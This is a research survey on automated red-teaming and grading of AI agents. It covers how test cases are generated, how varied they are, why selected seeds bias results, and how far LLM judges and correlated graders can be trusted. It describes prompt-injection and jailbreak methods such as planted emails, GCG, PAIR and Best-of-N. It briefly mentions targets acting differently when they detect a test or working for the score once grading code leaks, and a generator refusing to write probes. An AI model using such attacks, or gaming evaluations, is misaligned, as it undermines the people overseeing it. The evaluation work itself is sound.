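*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) generates seed test cases from the agent's tools and a list of risk categories. A language model first lists specific harmful outcomes that the tools make possible. For example, under "leak sensitive information", it might list leaking a password and leaking a social security number.

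In the second step, the model writes test cases for each outcome one at a time, with its earlier cases for that outcome as input. Each new case must differ from the earlier ones in its action path (the sequence of tool calls that leads to the harm) or in whether the environment contains something malicious. A case includes the user's request, the contents of any emails or files the agent will need, and the expected action path.

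Zhou and colleagues tested each of 16 agents on four risk categories. They asked for six outcomes per category and five cases per outcome, so each agent faced 30 cases per category. They compared the results with those from Agent-SafetyBench, a fixed benchmark, and from simpler ways of generating 30 cases.

| Method | Distinct action paths per agent and category |
|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 5.8 |
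| Independent cases for the whole category | 15.6 |
| Outcomes first, then independent cases | 18.3 |
| Outcomes first, then cases that must differ (SIRAJ) | 28.4 |

Listing outcomes first added about 3 paths, and showing the model its earlier cases added another 10. SIRAJ's large lead over Agent-SafetyBench comes mostly from having more cases, 1,920 compared with the benchmark's 429 for all the agents. When Zhou and colleagues cut SIRAJ's set to 429 cases, its average fell to 6.6, so at equal size it was only a little more varied than the benchmark. SIRAJ's main advantage is that it can keep adding cases with very little repetition.

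The 30 independent cases contained 6.68 distinct outcomes on average, more than the six that SIRAJ requested in the main experiment. SIRAJ produced more distinct outcomes than the independent cases only when the researchers asked for a longer list, and the number kept rising as they lengthened the list to 15, the longest they tried.

The path counts also refer to predicted paths rather than what the agents actually did. When attacks on agents using GPT-5-mini succeeded, the agents carried out the whole predicted path in 63.5 percent of cases and came close in most of the others.

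SIRAJ then strengthens the seeds that an agent refuses. An attacking model rewrites each one up to three times using the agent's trace, with instructions to preserve the original outcome and path. About 94 percent of the paths were still distinct after rewriting. Because SIRAJ searches from each seed separately, a success on one seed cannot draw budget away from the others. That protects against ending up with 40 rewordings of one weakness, but SIRAJ also cannot follow up a promising weakness the way CART does.

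### IntenTest: one seed for each kind of input

*INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the agent's tools, but it tests ordinary requests with no attacker. It uses equivalence class partitioning, a method from software testing in which the tester divides all possible inputs into groups that a program should treat alike, then tests an example from each group.

IntenTest applies this to every parameter of every tool, such as the recipient of an email or the end time of a booking. A language model sorts the parameter's possible values into three types:

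- Valid values, which the agent should act on. For a month, these are the numbers 1 to 12.
- Invalid values, such as month 13, which the agent should reject or question.
- Underspecified values, where the agent should ask the user for the missing information.

The model splits each type into finer classes and writes one seed task per class. A smart-lock tool for admitting guests, for example, has 19 classes. In one test of this tool, a user asked for weekly recurring access for a guest, which the tool does not support, and the agent gave the guest permanent access.

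For each seed, IntenTest searches for a wording that keeps the user's meaning but makes the agent go wrong. It generates many rewordings, has a small language model estimate how hard it is to recover the intended action from each, and runs the hardest ones on the agent. It also stores the kinds of rewording that worked, sorted by parameter type, and reuses them on similar tools.

Feng and colleagues tested 80 tool functions with 233 parameters. With up to five runs per class, IntenTest exposed errors in 55 to 74 percent of classes for an agent using GPT-4o-mini, depending on the domain and the type of input. A simpler method, in which a model reflected on its previous attempts, exposed errors in 42 to 66 percent. Both methods used the same classes, so the difference reflects IntenTest's rewording and ranking, not the partition.

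The partition's value shows up more clearly in a check of existing benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench has 60 test cases for one email-sending function, but Feng and colleagues' figures imply that these cover only 4 of its 35 classes. Another 100 cases involve a function for typing into a web search, and they cover one class out of seven. (Agent-SafetyBench's designers were testing safety, so they had no reason to aim for these classes.)

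IntenTest's classes describe the values in a tool call but not whether the user wanted the call. An attacker's address is a valid recipient, so a test set could cover every class for an email tool and still fail to detect an assistant that sends a document to a stranger.

### Keeping later probes different

Software testers spread out their test cases long before language models existed. In adaptive random testing, the tester chooses each new input to be far from the earlier ones, so that the tests cover the possible inputs evenly. The reasoning is that inputs that cause failures tend to lie close together, so if one input passes, its neighbours probably will too. The method uses the positions of earlier inputs to choose the next one, but not information about how the program failed.

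AdaT² applies a similar idea to statements about a customer-service agent's rules. Lin and colleagues convert each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They define the novelty of a statement *h* as

v(h) = 1 − max cos(e(h), e(h′)),

where e(h) is its embedding and the maximum runs over every statement h′ that already has an altered test. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If a statement's nearest used neighbour has a cosine of 0.9, its novelty is 0.1. One whose nearest neighbour has a cosine of 0.3 scores 0.7 and goes first. Without this rule, two differently worded versions of the same airline rule could each use up part of the budget.

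CART makes its Challenger responsible for variety. Before writing a probe, the Challenger receives short descriptions of the 12 most recent probes and the five with the highest risk scores. It must then change features such as the user's role, the subject area, the language, the data format or the source of authority. In tests of text-only models, it must name at least three features that visibly differ from recent probes. It must also prioritize variety over the chance of a high risk score.

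Showing the Challenger only 17 descriptions keeps the prompt short however long the run becomes, but by round 500 it leaves out 482 of the 499 earlier probes. The Challenger may then repeat an idea from round 100 without any sign that it is doing so. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest searching the full record for similar probes.

The model that writes the probe also reports what it changed, so a reviewer has to check whether the differences are real. Changing the role or format produces a new version of a test in the same category, but that version may not reveal a new weakness. CART relies on its selection rule to move between categories. Zhang and colleagues did not run CART without the variety rule, so the rule's effect is unknown.

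Some attackers only reword a failed attack, even when they are free to change everything. In a pilot, Dingeto and Leeney allowed up to three attempts at each of 107 scenarios. The first attempt succeeded in 92, which left 15 with retries. In nine of these, the attacker made substantial changes, such as a new cover story and type of document. In four (27 percent), it only reworded the attack, but the agent never called the tool the attack needed, and no rewording could change that. In the last two, the agent never read the planted text, so the attacker had learned nothing useful. Fifteen scenarios are too few for a reliable percentage, but they suggest that attacks may become less varied on the hardest cases, where variety is most needed.

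### Recording where each probe came from

CART gives every probe one of four lineage labels:

- *Seed replay*: the system sent a stored prompt unchanged, which it does only in the fixed comparison runs.
- *Seed adaptation*: the Challenger worked from a seed in a round reserved for stored cases.
- *Seed expansion*: the Challenger used a seed while following some other strategy, such as applying pressure.
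- *Self-generated*: the Challenger used no seed.

An auditor can use these labels to check how many of the reported failures came from published cases and how many came from cases the system generated itself. They can also trace a probe to a particular benchmark and check whether the target might have trained on it. In one run with three benchmarks available, four of the 41 probes were expansions of AgentHarm cases and the other 37 were self-generated, so it would have been misleading to describe the run as testing against three benchmarks.

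The labels come from the strategy and seed that the system recorded, not from a comparison of the texts. An "adaptation" may be nearly identical to its seed or have little in common with it. A "self-generated" probe may closely resemble a published case that the Challenger saw in training. To judge novelty, the auditor still has to read the probe alongside its possible sources.

### Measuring variety

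Researchers measure variety in several ways, and a set of tests can score high on any one measure while being narrow in some other way.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | How much the probes differ in meaning, on average | Emails on 40 different subjects may exploit one weakness |
| Distinct components | The questions, tactics or instructions that went into the probes | Two components may be near copies, and one may lead to many different tests |
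| Categories covered | Risk categories or input classes with at least one probe | Differences within a category, and anything not on the list |
| Distinct action paths | Different sequences of tool calls | The content of the calls, so emailing a password and emailing a bank statement look the same |

AdaT² shows that a count of components can be a poor measure of how varied the tests are. Lin and colleagues compared several rules for choosing an instruction. One rule used the same instruction in about 85 percent of its attempts, yet its tests covered about as many additional policy boundaries as AdaT²'s own rule, which used its most common instruction in about a third. Random choice spread its attempts most evenly over the instructions but covered about three fewer boundaries, out of 17 or 18. The repetitive rule still chose its statements by novelty, which probably explains why its tests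 remained varied.

None of these measures counts separate weaknesses, which is what a developer most wants to know. A developer can estimate that number by fixing one weakness and rerunning all the recorded failures, since those that disappear together probably had the same cause. This takes much more work than comparing embeddings.

### Does success come at the expense of variety?

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured both the success and the variety of attacks on chat models. Its attacking model receives an instruction that combines a harmful question with a tactic for disguising it. The 50,500 questions and 13,311 tactics make about 670 million possible pairs. An earlier system, WildTeaming, chose pairs at random.

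Adaptive Instruction Composition draws 500 random pairs for each attempt. A small neural network predicts each pair's chance of success from its embeddings, and the system chooses one by a form of Thompson sampling. The network learns from every result, so a success also raises its predictions for pairs with similar meanings. The system never reuses a pair that has worked, but it can still choose similar ones. Zymet and colleagues tried a "subtle" setting that explores more and an "aggressive" one that concentrates on what has worked. The table shows the results of 10,000 attempts against Llama-3-70B.

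| Choice of pairs | Successes | Distinct questions in successes | Distinct tactics in successes | Average similarity of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 | 876 | 0.146 |
| Subtle | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.152 |
| Aggressive | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.240 |

Switching from random choice to the subtle setting raised successes by 77 percent and distinct questions by 53 percent, while the questions became hardly more alike. Under random choice, some attempts were wasted on pairs with little chance of working. Avoiding those pairs left more attempts that could produce distinct questions.

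The trade-off appeared between the subtle and aggressive settings. The aggressive search had nearly three times as many successes, but they involved fewer distinct questions, and those questions were more alike. Each successful question appeared in more than four successes on average, compared with about 1.2 in the subtle search. Yet the number of distinct tactics doubled. The aggressive search was the most varied of the three when measured by the number of tactics, but the least varied when measured by the similarity of the questions. The other two target models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, showed the same pattern.

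The size of the trade-off also depended on how many tactics each instruction combined. Against Llama-3.3-70B, the aggressive search with one tactic per instruction had 5,579 successes and a question similarity of 0.240. With three tactics per instruction, it had 3,711 successes, still twice as many as random choice, and the similarity fell to 0.170, close to the 0.159 from random choice.

Zymet and colleagues also ran the system on HarmBench, a public benchmark, with up to 150 attempts at each of 400 harmful requests. The system succeeded at least once on every request against Mistral-7B and on 93 percent against Llama-3-70B. Because the benchmark supplied the requests, these rates do not show whether the search could find varied requests itself.

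### How the choice of seeds biases results

If testers keep only the seeds that have already worked, the success rate will be high before the search begins. Dingeto and Leeney generated 1,731 scenarios in which an agent carries out a routine request while reading content that an attacker controls. They kept only the 648 on which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had failed at least partly. To balance the set, they then kept at most five for each combination of business service and attack type, which left 258. They ran 215 of these before reaching a time limit.

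Across eight models, attacks succeeded at least partly in 32 to 81 percent of these scenarios. Haiku's own rate was 79.5 percent, although attacks had ever worked on it in only 37 percent of the original 1,731. The two figures come from different runs, so the gap between them is not an exact measure of the bias, but it suggests that the bias is large. Dingeto and Leeney accordingly describe their absolute rates as upper bounds. (Haiku also resisted about a fifth of the scenarios this time, even though it had failed on all of them before and the attacker had up to five attempts.)

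The generated scenarios needed some filtering because some were broken, for example by naming tools that didn't exist. But a filter that keeps only the scenarios Haiku failed removes the ones Haiku handled safely along with the broken ones, and the safely handled ones should have been kept.

Dingeto and Leeney base their conclusions on the ranking of the models instead. The filter can affect the ranking too. It excludes scenarios that exploit weaknesses Haiku doesn't have, so a model with different weaknesses may look safer than it is. Comparisons with Haiku are the least reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 47 points lower than Haiku, and Dingeto and Leeney attribute the gap to better alignment training, but part of it may arise because they selected scenarios on which Haiku failed. Testers could reduce this problem by filtering with a model excluded from the comparison, or by running a sample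 of the discarded scenarios on every model. Dingeto and Leeney plan to report on the scenarios they left out.

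## What can tell whether the agent failed?

Every success rate in the previous section depends on a grader's verdicts. For example, Dingeto and Leeney kept only the scenarios that an LLM judge decided Claude Haiku had failed. In an adaptive test, a wrong verdict enters the final count and also misdirects the search.

A grader uses an oracle to decide whether the agent failed. Testers can choose from six main kinds of oracle, and the table shows how each applies to the email assistant and its planted email.

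| Oracle | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the final state | After the run, the sent folder contains a message the user did not request | Lasting damage, whatever route the agent took | Harm that leaves no lasting change, such as reading a private file |
| Planted marker or forbidden tool call | The document contains an invented account number, and the number appears in an outgoing message | The exact event the tester anticipated | Variants the tester did not anticipate |
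| Relation between two runs | Removing the planted instruction changes which messages the assistant sends | Unexpected effects of a known change | Errors that occur in both runs |
| Panel of independent implementations | Of four separately built assistants, only one sends the document | Behaviour that sets one agent apart | Failures that all of them share |
| LLM judge | A model reads the trace and applies written criteria | Failures that take interpretation to recognise | Cases where the wording of the trace misleads the judge |
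| Human | A reviewer reads the trace | Problems that nobody thought to put in the criteria | Small details in long traces, and most cases in a large test |

A program can apply the first four without interpreting anything, but someone must first work out what the program should compare.

### Final states and planted markers

A final-state check examines the mailbox, files or database after the agent stops. It would detect the document being sent by a route the tester had not considered, but not if the assistant then deleted the copy in the sent folder. The check also needs an environment that the agent's actions really change. CART's imitation tools do not provide one, so Zhang and colleagues rely on the record of calls. They compare the calls with a list of dangerous patterns and plant a "canary", a harmless marker that shows whether the agent followed a hidden instruction.

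*ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a platform on which an attacking program and a defending program compete over a chatbot. The chatbot's document store is planted with invented secrets, such as account numbers and override codes. A chatbot under pressure may make up something that looks confidential, and a judge reading only the reply could mistake it for a leak. The platform can tell the two apart because it has a list of the planted secrets, and a real leak reproduces an item on that list.

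Before a contest, the participants can also declare "evidence markers", which prove that the attacker reached its objective. If a marker matches, the round ends without a model judging the outcome. The platform stores the matched marker with the round so an auditor can check the verdict. If no marker matches, an LLM judge scores the round against the attacker's declared objective or, if there is none, the operator's.

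The declaration matters because a grader with the wrong objective can record a successful attack as a failure. For example, a grader that checks only for leaked data would miss an attack that made the chatbot break a business rule. ACEA also separates success from "partial" rounds, in which the attacker missed its objective but the chatbot disclosed something else confidential. An earlier version counted these rounds inconsistently, and the results of one 30-round contest added up to 27.

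A correct verdict that an attack did no harm does not show that the defence stopped it. In one thirty-round run, a deliberately minimal defence had a perfect defence rate even though it blocked no attacks, because the chatbot itself refused all thirty. Shen and colleagues therefore report a second rate that counts only the attacks the defence blocked or filtered.

A marker can give the wrong result if its matching rule is too narrow or too broad. A search for an exact account number would miss the number if the chatbot wrote it with a space between the digits. A search of the whole trace for the attacker's address would wrongly fail an assistant that quoted the address in a warning to the user. The tester can avoid the second mistake by looking for the address only in the recipient field of a send call.

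### Comparing two runs

Sometimes a tester doesn't know the correct output but does know how a change to the input should affect it. Software engineers call a test based on this knowledge a metamorphic test. For the email assistant, the tester could run the same request with and without the planted instruction and require the same outgoing messages both times. This would catch the assistant if the planted instruction made it send the document to any address.

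Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, apply the idea to agents that keep a memory between sessions. Such an agent can store correct information and still use it badly. Their tool, U-Fuzz, starts from a copy of the agent's memory and a question about it. It changes one of the two and fixes the correct effect before running the agent. Suppose the memory says that Emma lives in Chicago and the question is where she lives:

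- *Update*: U-Fuzz adds that Emma now lives in Seattle, so the answer should become Seattle.
- *Deletion*: it removes the only record of where Emma lives, so the agent should no longer give an answer.
- *Unrelated change*: it adds that Bob prefers skiing, so the answer should stay the same.

U-Fuzz can also change the question while keeping the memory the same. A rephrased question should get the same answer as the original, and a question about Bob's home should be answered from Bob's record. A question about something that was never in the memory should get no factual answer.

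U-Fuzz checks the memory system's own records to confirm that a change took effect before it counts a memory test as valid. It never asks the agent whether it remembers the new fact, because that would use the behaviour under test to validate the test. It also gives each run a separate copy of the memory. The records the agent retrieves guide the search, not the verdicts. In 8,000 runs on each of four memory systems, U-Fuzz found an average of 45 to 73 distinct failures per system, compared with 13 to 22 for random changes.

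When the tester can see which records the agent retrieves, U-Fuzz counts an update as a failure if the old Chicago record ranks above the new Seattle one, even if the agent answers "Seattle". Some of these failures may never affect a user, and some memory systems keep old records on purpose. When the tester can see only the reply, U-Fuzz can still detect a wrong answer, but it can't show whether the agent retrieved the wrong record or misread the right one.

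If the same error occurs in both runs, the relation still holds, so the test misses it. For example, an assistant that sends documents to strangers unprompted would do so with or without the planted email. U-Fuzz reduces this problem by also storing the expected answer to each question. The opposite mistake occurs when chance variation between runs breaks the relation even though nothing relevant has changed.

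Testers can also compare several independently built agents instead of two runs. If four assistants each list a company's overdue invoices and one list differs from the others, that list is worth checking. This method works best when a task has one right outcome, because two assistants can write very different replies to the same customer without either being wrong. If all four assistants run on the same model, they may also all make the same mistake.

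### How well LLM judges cope with attacks

Much of what testers want to grade has no marker or expected answer to check for, so they give the trace or reply to an LLM judge. Researchers usually validate such judges against human ratings on a fixed set of examples, and agreement is often very high. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) examined whether judges remain as accurate when someone is attacking the model.

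The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and put them to four open-weight chat models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They used five attack conditions:

- *Direct prompting* sends the request unchanged and samples many replies.
- *GCG* adds a string of characters optimised to make the model begin with an agreement.
- *GCG-REINFORCE* does the same but includes a judge's score in the optimisation.
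- *PAIR* has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly.
- *Best-of-N* sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies and keeps the reply that a judge rates most likely to be harmful.

The StrongREJECT judge first scored the replies, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. They used a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or more as harmful. A reply counted as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. The researchers labelled 2,370 of the 6,642 replies themselves and used a labelling service for the rest. When they reviewed 90 of the service's assignments, they agreed with 95 percent of the labels.

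Only 1,437 of the labelled replies, or 22 percent, were harmful. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but it also reports that the lowest rating was the most common, which fits the 22 percent figure. Nearly four in five of the replies that StrongREJECT flagged in this sample were therefore harmless.

The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. For the main comparison, they balanced the data so that half the replies from each pairing of model and attack were harmful. This left 2,746 replies, on which guessing would be right half the time. Three of the four judges had overall accuracies of 51, 54 and 59 percent. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the replies. When the prompts were direct, HarmBench's classifier was right on 45 percent of replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58 percent of those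 from the larger Gemma model. Moving the threshold for "harmful" would not have solved the problem. AUROC measures how well a judge's scores separate harmful replies from harmless ones across all thresholds, and chance gives 0.5. JailJudge's AUROC on the Llama replies ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attacks.

These errors favour attacks that make many attempts. An attack usually counts as successful on a request if the judge flags any of the replies, so Best-of-N gives the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but it dropped to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. Human ratings of how harmful the replies were also stayed largely flat as the attacks were optimised.

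Multiplying by precision is a rough correction. If 22 percent of flagged replies are really harmful, one flagged reply gives a 22 percent chance that the attack worked. Ten flagged replies would give a 92 percent chance if the judge's mistakes were unrelated, but mistakes on the same request probably are related. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

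Agreement among the four judges was not a reliable sign that they were correct. On several of the 100 requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. Their average scores did not clearly correlate with the human ratings either.

The study has important limits. Its targets were chat models that answered in text and used no tools. The four judges are specialised classifiers, mostly built on old models. Their task was also harder than ordinary grading, because StrongREJECT had already removed most of the plain refusals, which any judge should recognise. Their accuracy on a normal mix of replies would be higher. Nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT did not flag as successful attacks, so the number of real successes it missed is unknown. The correction for precision can therefore only lower an attack's success rate, even if the true rate is higher.

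Newer judges may still have this problem. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) tested an attack that buries harmful content in long, scholarly replies. Recent general-purpose models agreed closely with one another when judging the results, but overstated the success rate by about 15 to 25 percentage points compared with human raters. The comparison used only 20 samples.

Human labels are not always clear either. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 replies to jailbreak attempts and discussed every disagreement, but still left 108 as ambiguous or partial. On the other 132, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times (78 percent) and Llama-Guard 102 times (77 percent). The sample deliberately included many replies on which automatic judges disagreed, so ambiguity is probably less common in ordinary use. But if two people cannot decide how to label a reply after discussing it,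 a judge's "error" on that reply may only reflect a different threshold for what counts as failure.

### How small error rates add up

Even an accurate grader can produce badly wrong results in a long search. Suppose that it wrongly flags a share *a* of harmless attempts and that its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

Assume that a grader wrongly records a failure in 2 percent of attempts where the agent did not fail, and that these errors are independent. A search that makes up to 50 attempts and stops at the first recorded failure would then have a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent, chance of reporting an agent that never fails as broken.

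| Attempts | Grader wrongly flags 2% | Grader wrongly flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |
| 200 | 98% | 18% |

If the tester ran such searches for 100 different goals, a perfectly safe agent would have a measured attack success rate of about 64 percent per goal. The measured rate per attempt would be only 2 percent if every search used all its attempts. Real graders can have false-positive rates much higher than 2 percent, and *ATTCK-R* (2026) estimated a rate of 12 percent for its own judge.

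A grader's mistakes are seldom fully independent of one another. If it misreads one kind of summary, its false alarms may be concentrated in a few goals, and fewer goals will look broken than if the mistakes were independent. But feedback can make the problem worse by drawing more probes towards a false alarm.

A second grader can check each alarm before it counts. If it also wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless attempts, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first grader's, both will wrongly flag the same attempt 0.04 percent of the time. The chance of at least one confirmed false alarm in 50 harmless attempts then falls from 64 percent to 2 percent. But if the second grader repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the chance is about 40 percent. The benefit of a second grader depends on how often both are wrong about the same case, which cannot be worked out from their agreement rate alone.

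### High agreement on agent tests

Two checks of judges for agent testing look far more encouraging than the Coin Flip results. Zhang and colleagues had six language models review all 282 verdicts from a CART run in which a seventh model, Kimi, had played every role. The reviewers agreed with the original pass or fail in 98.9 percent of the 1,692 reviews and accepted the whole judgment, including its reasoning and evidence, in 97.5 percent.

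Dingeto and Leeney had GPT-5.4 rescore 178 AgentRedBench attempts from the same stored traces that Claude Haiku had already judged. The two judges agreed on whether the attack had done at least partial harm in 164 of the 178 attempts (92.1 percent). In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 scored a partial success where Haiku scored none. Haiku had also been the attacker and the target in these attempts, and its stricter scoring in most of the disagreements gives some reassurance that it was not exaggerating its own success as an attacker.

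Dingeto and Leeney also report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each judge found harm at random, at its usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Haiku found harm in 92 of the 178 attempts and GPT-5.4 in 100, so two random judges with those rates would have agreed about half the time. The observed agreement of 92.1 percent gives a kappa of 0.84.

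Kappa corrects raw agreement for chance, so the same raw agreement can produce a very different kappa when nearly all the verdicts are the same. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) used three LLM judges to confirm failures by a small language model chosen because it was easy to break. Pairs of judges agreed on 80 to 87 percent of responses, yet kappa ranged from −0.05 to −0.11. The study covers 45 starting cases, but these percentages match the 30 in its pilot. If they come from the pilot, one judge passed one response and failed 29, and another passed three and failed 27. They never passed the same response, so they agreed on 26 of the 30, or 87 percent. Two random judges with the same pass rates would also have agreed on about 87 percent, so kappa is about zero.

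In such lopsided data, kappa depends on very few cases. If the first judge's only pass had also been one of the second judge's three, agreement would have risen from 87 to 93 percent and kappa from −0.05 to 0.47. A kappa near zero is therefore weak evidence about the judges. Khandelwal treats the low value as a sign of how common failures were and recommends reporting disagreement by type of task. The panel split on a third of the instruction-following cases and none of the reasoning cases.

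Rare failures can hide disagreement in the same way. Seven CART judges scored the same fixed set of prompts and replies, and their reported failure rates ran from 0 to 5.5 percent. They must have agreed on most cases, since nearly everything passed, but two of them found no failures. The high pass rate alone probably doesn't explain the 98.9 percent agreement in CART's audit. If that run failed at the 17.5 percent rate Zhang and colleagues report elsewhere for Kimi in all three roles, judges who failed cases at random at that rate would have agreed about 71 percent of the time.

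### Do concrete criteria explain the difference?

The judge in AgentRedBench has an unusually clear task. Each scenario specifies an item, such as a token, a web address or an email recipient, and the trace shows whether the agent used it. Judges in the Coin Flip study had to decide whether a reply amounted to harmful compliance, which reasonable people disagree about.

Some evidence suggests that judgments are more reliable when they concern what the agent did. In CART's audit, reviewers accepted every judgment about permission creep and tool-combination abuse, which both concern the agent's actions. They accepted only 90 percent of judgments about whether the model had expressed the right degree of uncertainty. The categories are small, with between 9 and 16 cases each. A separate check of agent traces did use human reviewers. In *SynChain* (2026), an LLM judge looking for evidence of executed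 actions agreed with blinded human reviewers on 96 of 100 traces, and all four of its errors were false positives.

Khandelwal's results complicate the explanation. The judges disagreed most often on the instruction-following cases, even though the criteria for these were also concrete, such as "exactly 3 sentences". In one case, the prompt asked for both exactly three sentences and a detailed explanation, and the model wrote several paragraphs. Two judges failed the response and one passed it, so the precise criterion did not settle how to grade a response to conflicting requests.

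The studies also measured different things. The Coin Flip figures compare judges with people, on replies selected because another judge had flagged them. The CART and AgentRedBench figures compare language models with other language models, without human labels, on tests that included many straightforward cases. Two judges that made identical mistakes would score 100 percent. CART's reviewers also saw the original judgment after making their own assessment, which may have biased their final answers towards it. Concrete criteria probably explain part of the difference, but measuring their effect would require the same judges to grade the same traces with and without them, and people to label the results.

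### Errors that coincide

Two graders are independent if a mistake by one on a given case does not change the chance that the other is also wrong. Graders that were built by different companies or that often disagree are not necessarily independent.

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. They ran every version on a million inputs. Most versions failed very rarely, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because the students had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the task. Separately written programs can therefore all agree on a wrong answer more often than their individual reliability would suggest.

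Language models show a similar pattern. The Coin Flip study took replies that three of the four judges had misjudged and measured how often the remaining judge was right. Accuracy fell from 54 percent overall to 17 percent for one judge, from 59 to 30 for another and from 51 to 23 for a third. If the judges' errors had been unrelated, accuracy would have stayed about the same.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer to each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated and converted the result into an effective number of independent votes:

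n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items and the best single model on 71.8 percent. Some of the shared errors were on items that people also found hard, but Kohli estimates that difficulty explains less than half of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent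 judges would have achieved.

These were short language puzzles, and the correlation may be lower for traces with a clear forbidden action. If the correlation were the same among CART's six reviewers, they would be equivalent to about two independent votes, and their 1,692 reviews would be much weaker evidence than 1,692 independent reviews.

Graders can still make the same mistakes when they follow detailed criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a specialised grading model with general-purpose language models, all of which graded answers against written rubrics. In 82 of the 83 cases where the specialised model was confidently wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

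Two graders are less likely to make the same mistake if they work in different ways. A search for a planted account number may miss the number if it has spaces in it, but persuasive writing cannot change the result. An LLM judge might recognise the number despite the spaces but accept a false excuse for sending it. To measure how often two such graders are both wrong about the same case, the tester needs human labels on a random sample of cases, including some that both graders passed.

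## What should the generator, the agent and the grader be kept from sharing?

Even two graders that work in different ways offer little protection if the generator can practise against both of them. Testers therefore try to keep the parts of a test system separate. The word "separate" can mean three things here:

- *Different models*: the generator, target and grader run on different language models, which makes them less likely to share blind spots.
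- *Different information*: each part receives only what its job requires. A grader needs the trace, for example, but not the generator's opinion of it.
- *Different access*: each part can read and change only its own files and machines, so the target cannot open the grader's code or edit the trace.

A system can have one kind of separation without the others. CART can run a single model in all three roles, with a different prompt for each. Conversely, a tester could use models from three companies but leave the grading criteria in a folder that the target can open.

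### What may pass between the parts

| Direction | What may pass | What can leak | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator to target | The probe | Signs that this is a test | The target behaves better than it would in real use |
| Target to generator | Replies and, where available, traces | The target's tone and attitude | The generator drops its goal |
| Generator to grader | The task and the rule for failure | The generator's mistaken expectations | The grader repeats the mistake |
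| Grader to generator | Verdicts meant to guide the search | Verdicts meant for the final score | The search exploits the grader's errors |
| Target to grader | A complete trace | Persuasive text, or an altered trace | The grader passes a failure |
| Grader to target | Nothing | Criteria, answers or grading code | The target works for the score instead of the task |

A target can influence the generator by talking to it. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested chat models with a generator that had been trained on single adversarial prompts but had to hold whole conversations. In early trials of 30 turns, the generator began to drift from its goal after about 15 turns and picked up the target's helpful tone. By the end it was thanking the target for its insights. Owiredu-Ashley shortened the conversations to 10 rounds and told the generator not to imitate the target, which reduced the problem.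 The generator still refused on three occasions to write a probe, always in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's refusals may have triggered what remained of the generator's own safety training. Each time the generator refused, it used up a round without testing Gemini, which made Gemini look more robust than it was.

Information can also pass from the generator to the grader. In CART, the Challenger writes down the safe behaviour it expects, and the Judge receives this note with the Target's response. The note helps the Judge understand the test, but if the expectation is wrong, the Judge could fail a safe response.

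### How a search learns its grader's mistakes

Suppose the email assistant's grader searches the whole trace for the attacker's address, so it also fails the assistant for quoting the address in a warning. The generator starts with 50 subtle emails and 50 clumsy ones. The subtle emails make the assistant send the document 5 percent of the time. The clumsy ones never do, but 20 percent of them prompt a warning that quotes the address.

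| | Subtle emails | Clumsy emails | Real failures | False alarms | Recorded failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 probes | 50 | 50 | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5% |
| Next 100 probes | 10 | 90 | 0.5 | 18 | 18.5% |

The clumsy emails produce more recorded failures, so the search moves towards them. The recorded failure rate rises by half, while the number of real failures falls by four-fifths. One in five of the grader's alarms is real in the first hundred probes, but fewer than one in thirty is real in the second hundred. A person who checked the alarms only after the first hundred would therefore overestimate the grader's later reliability.

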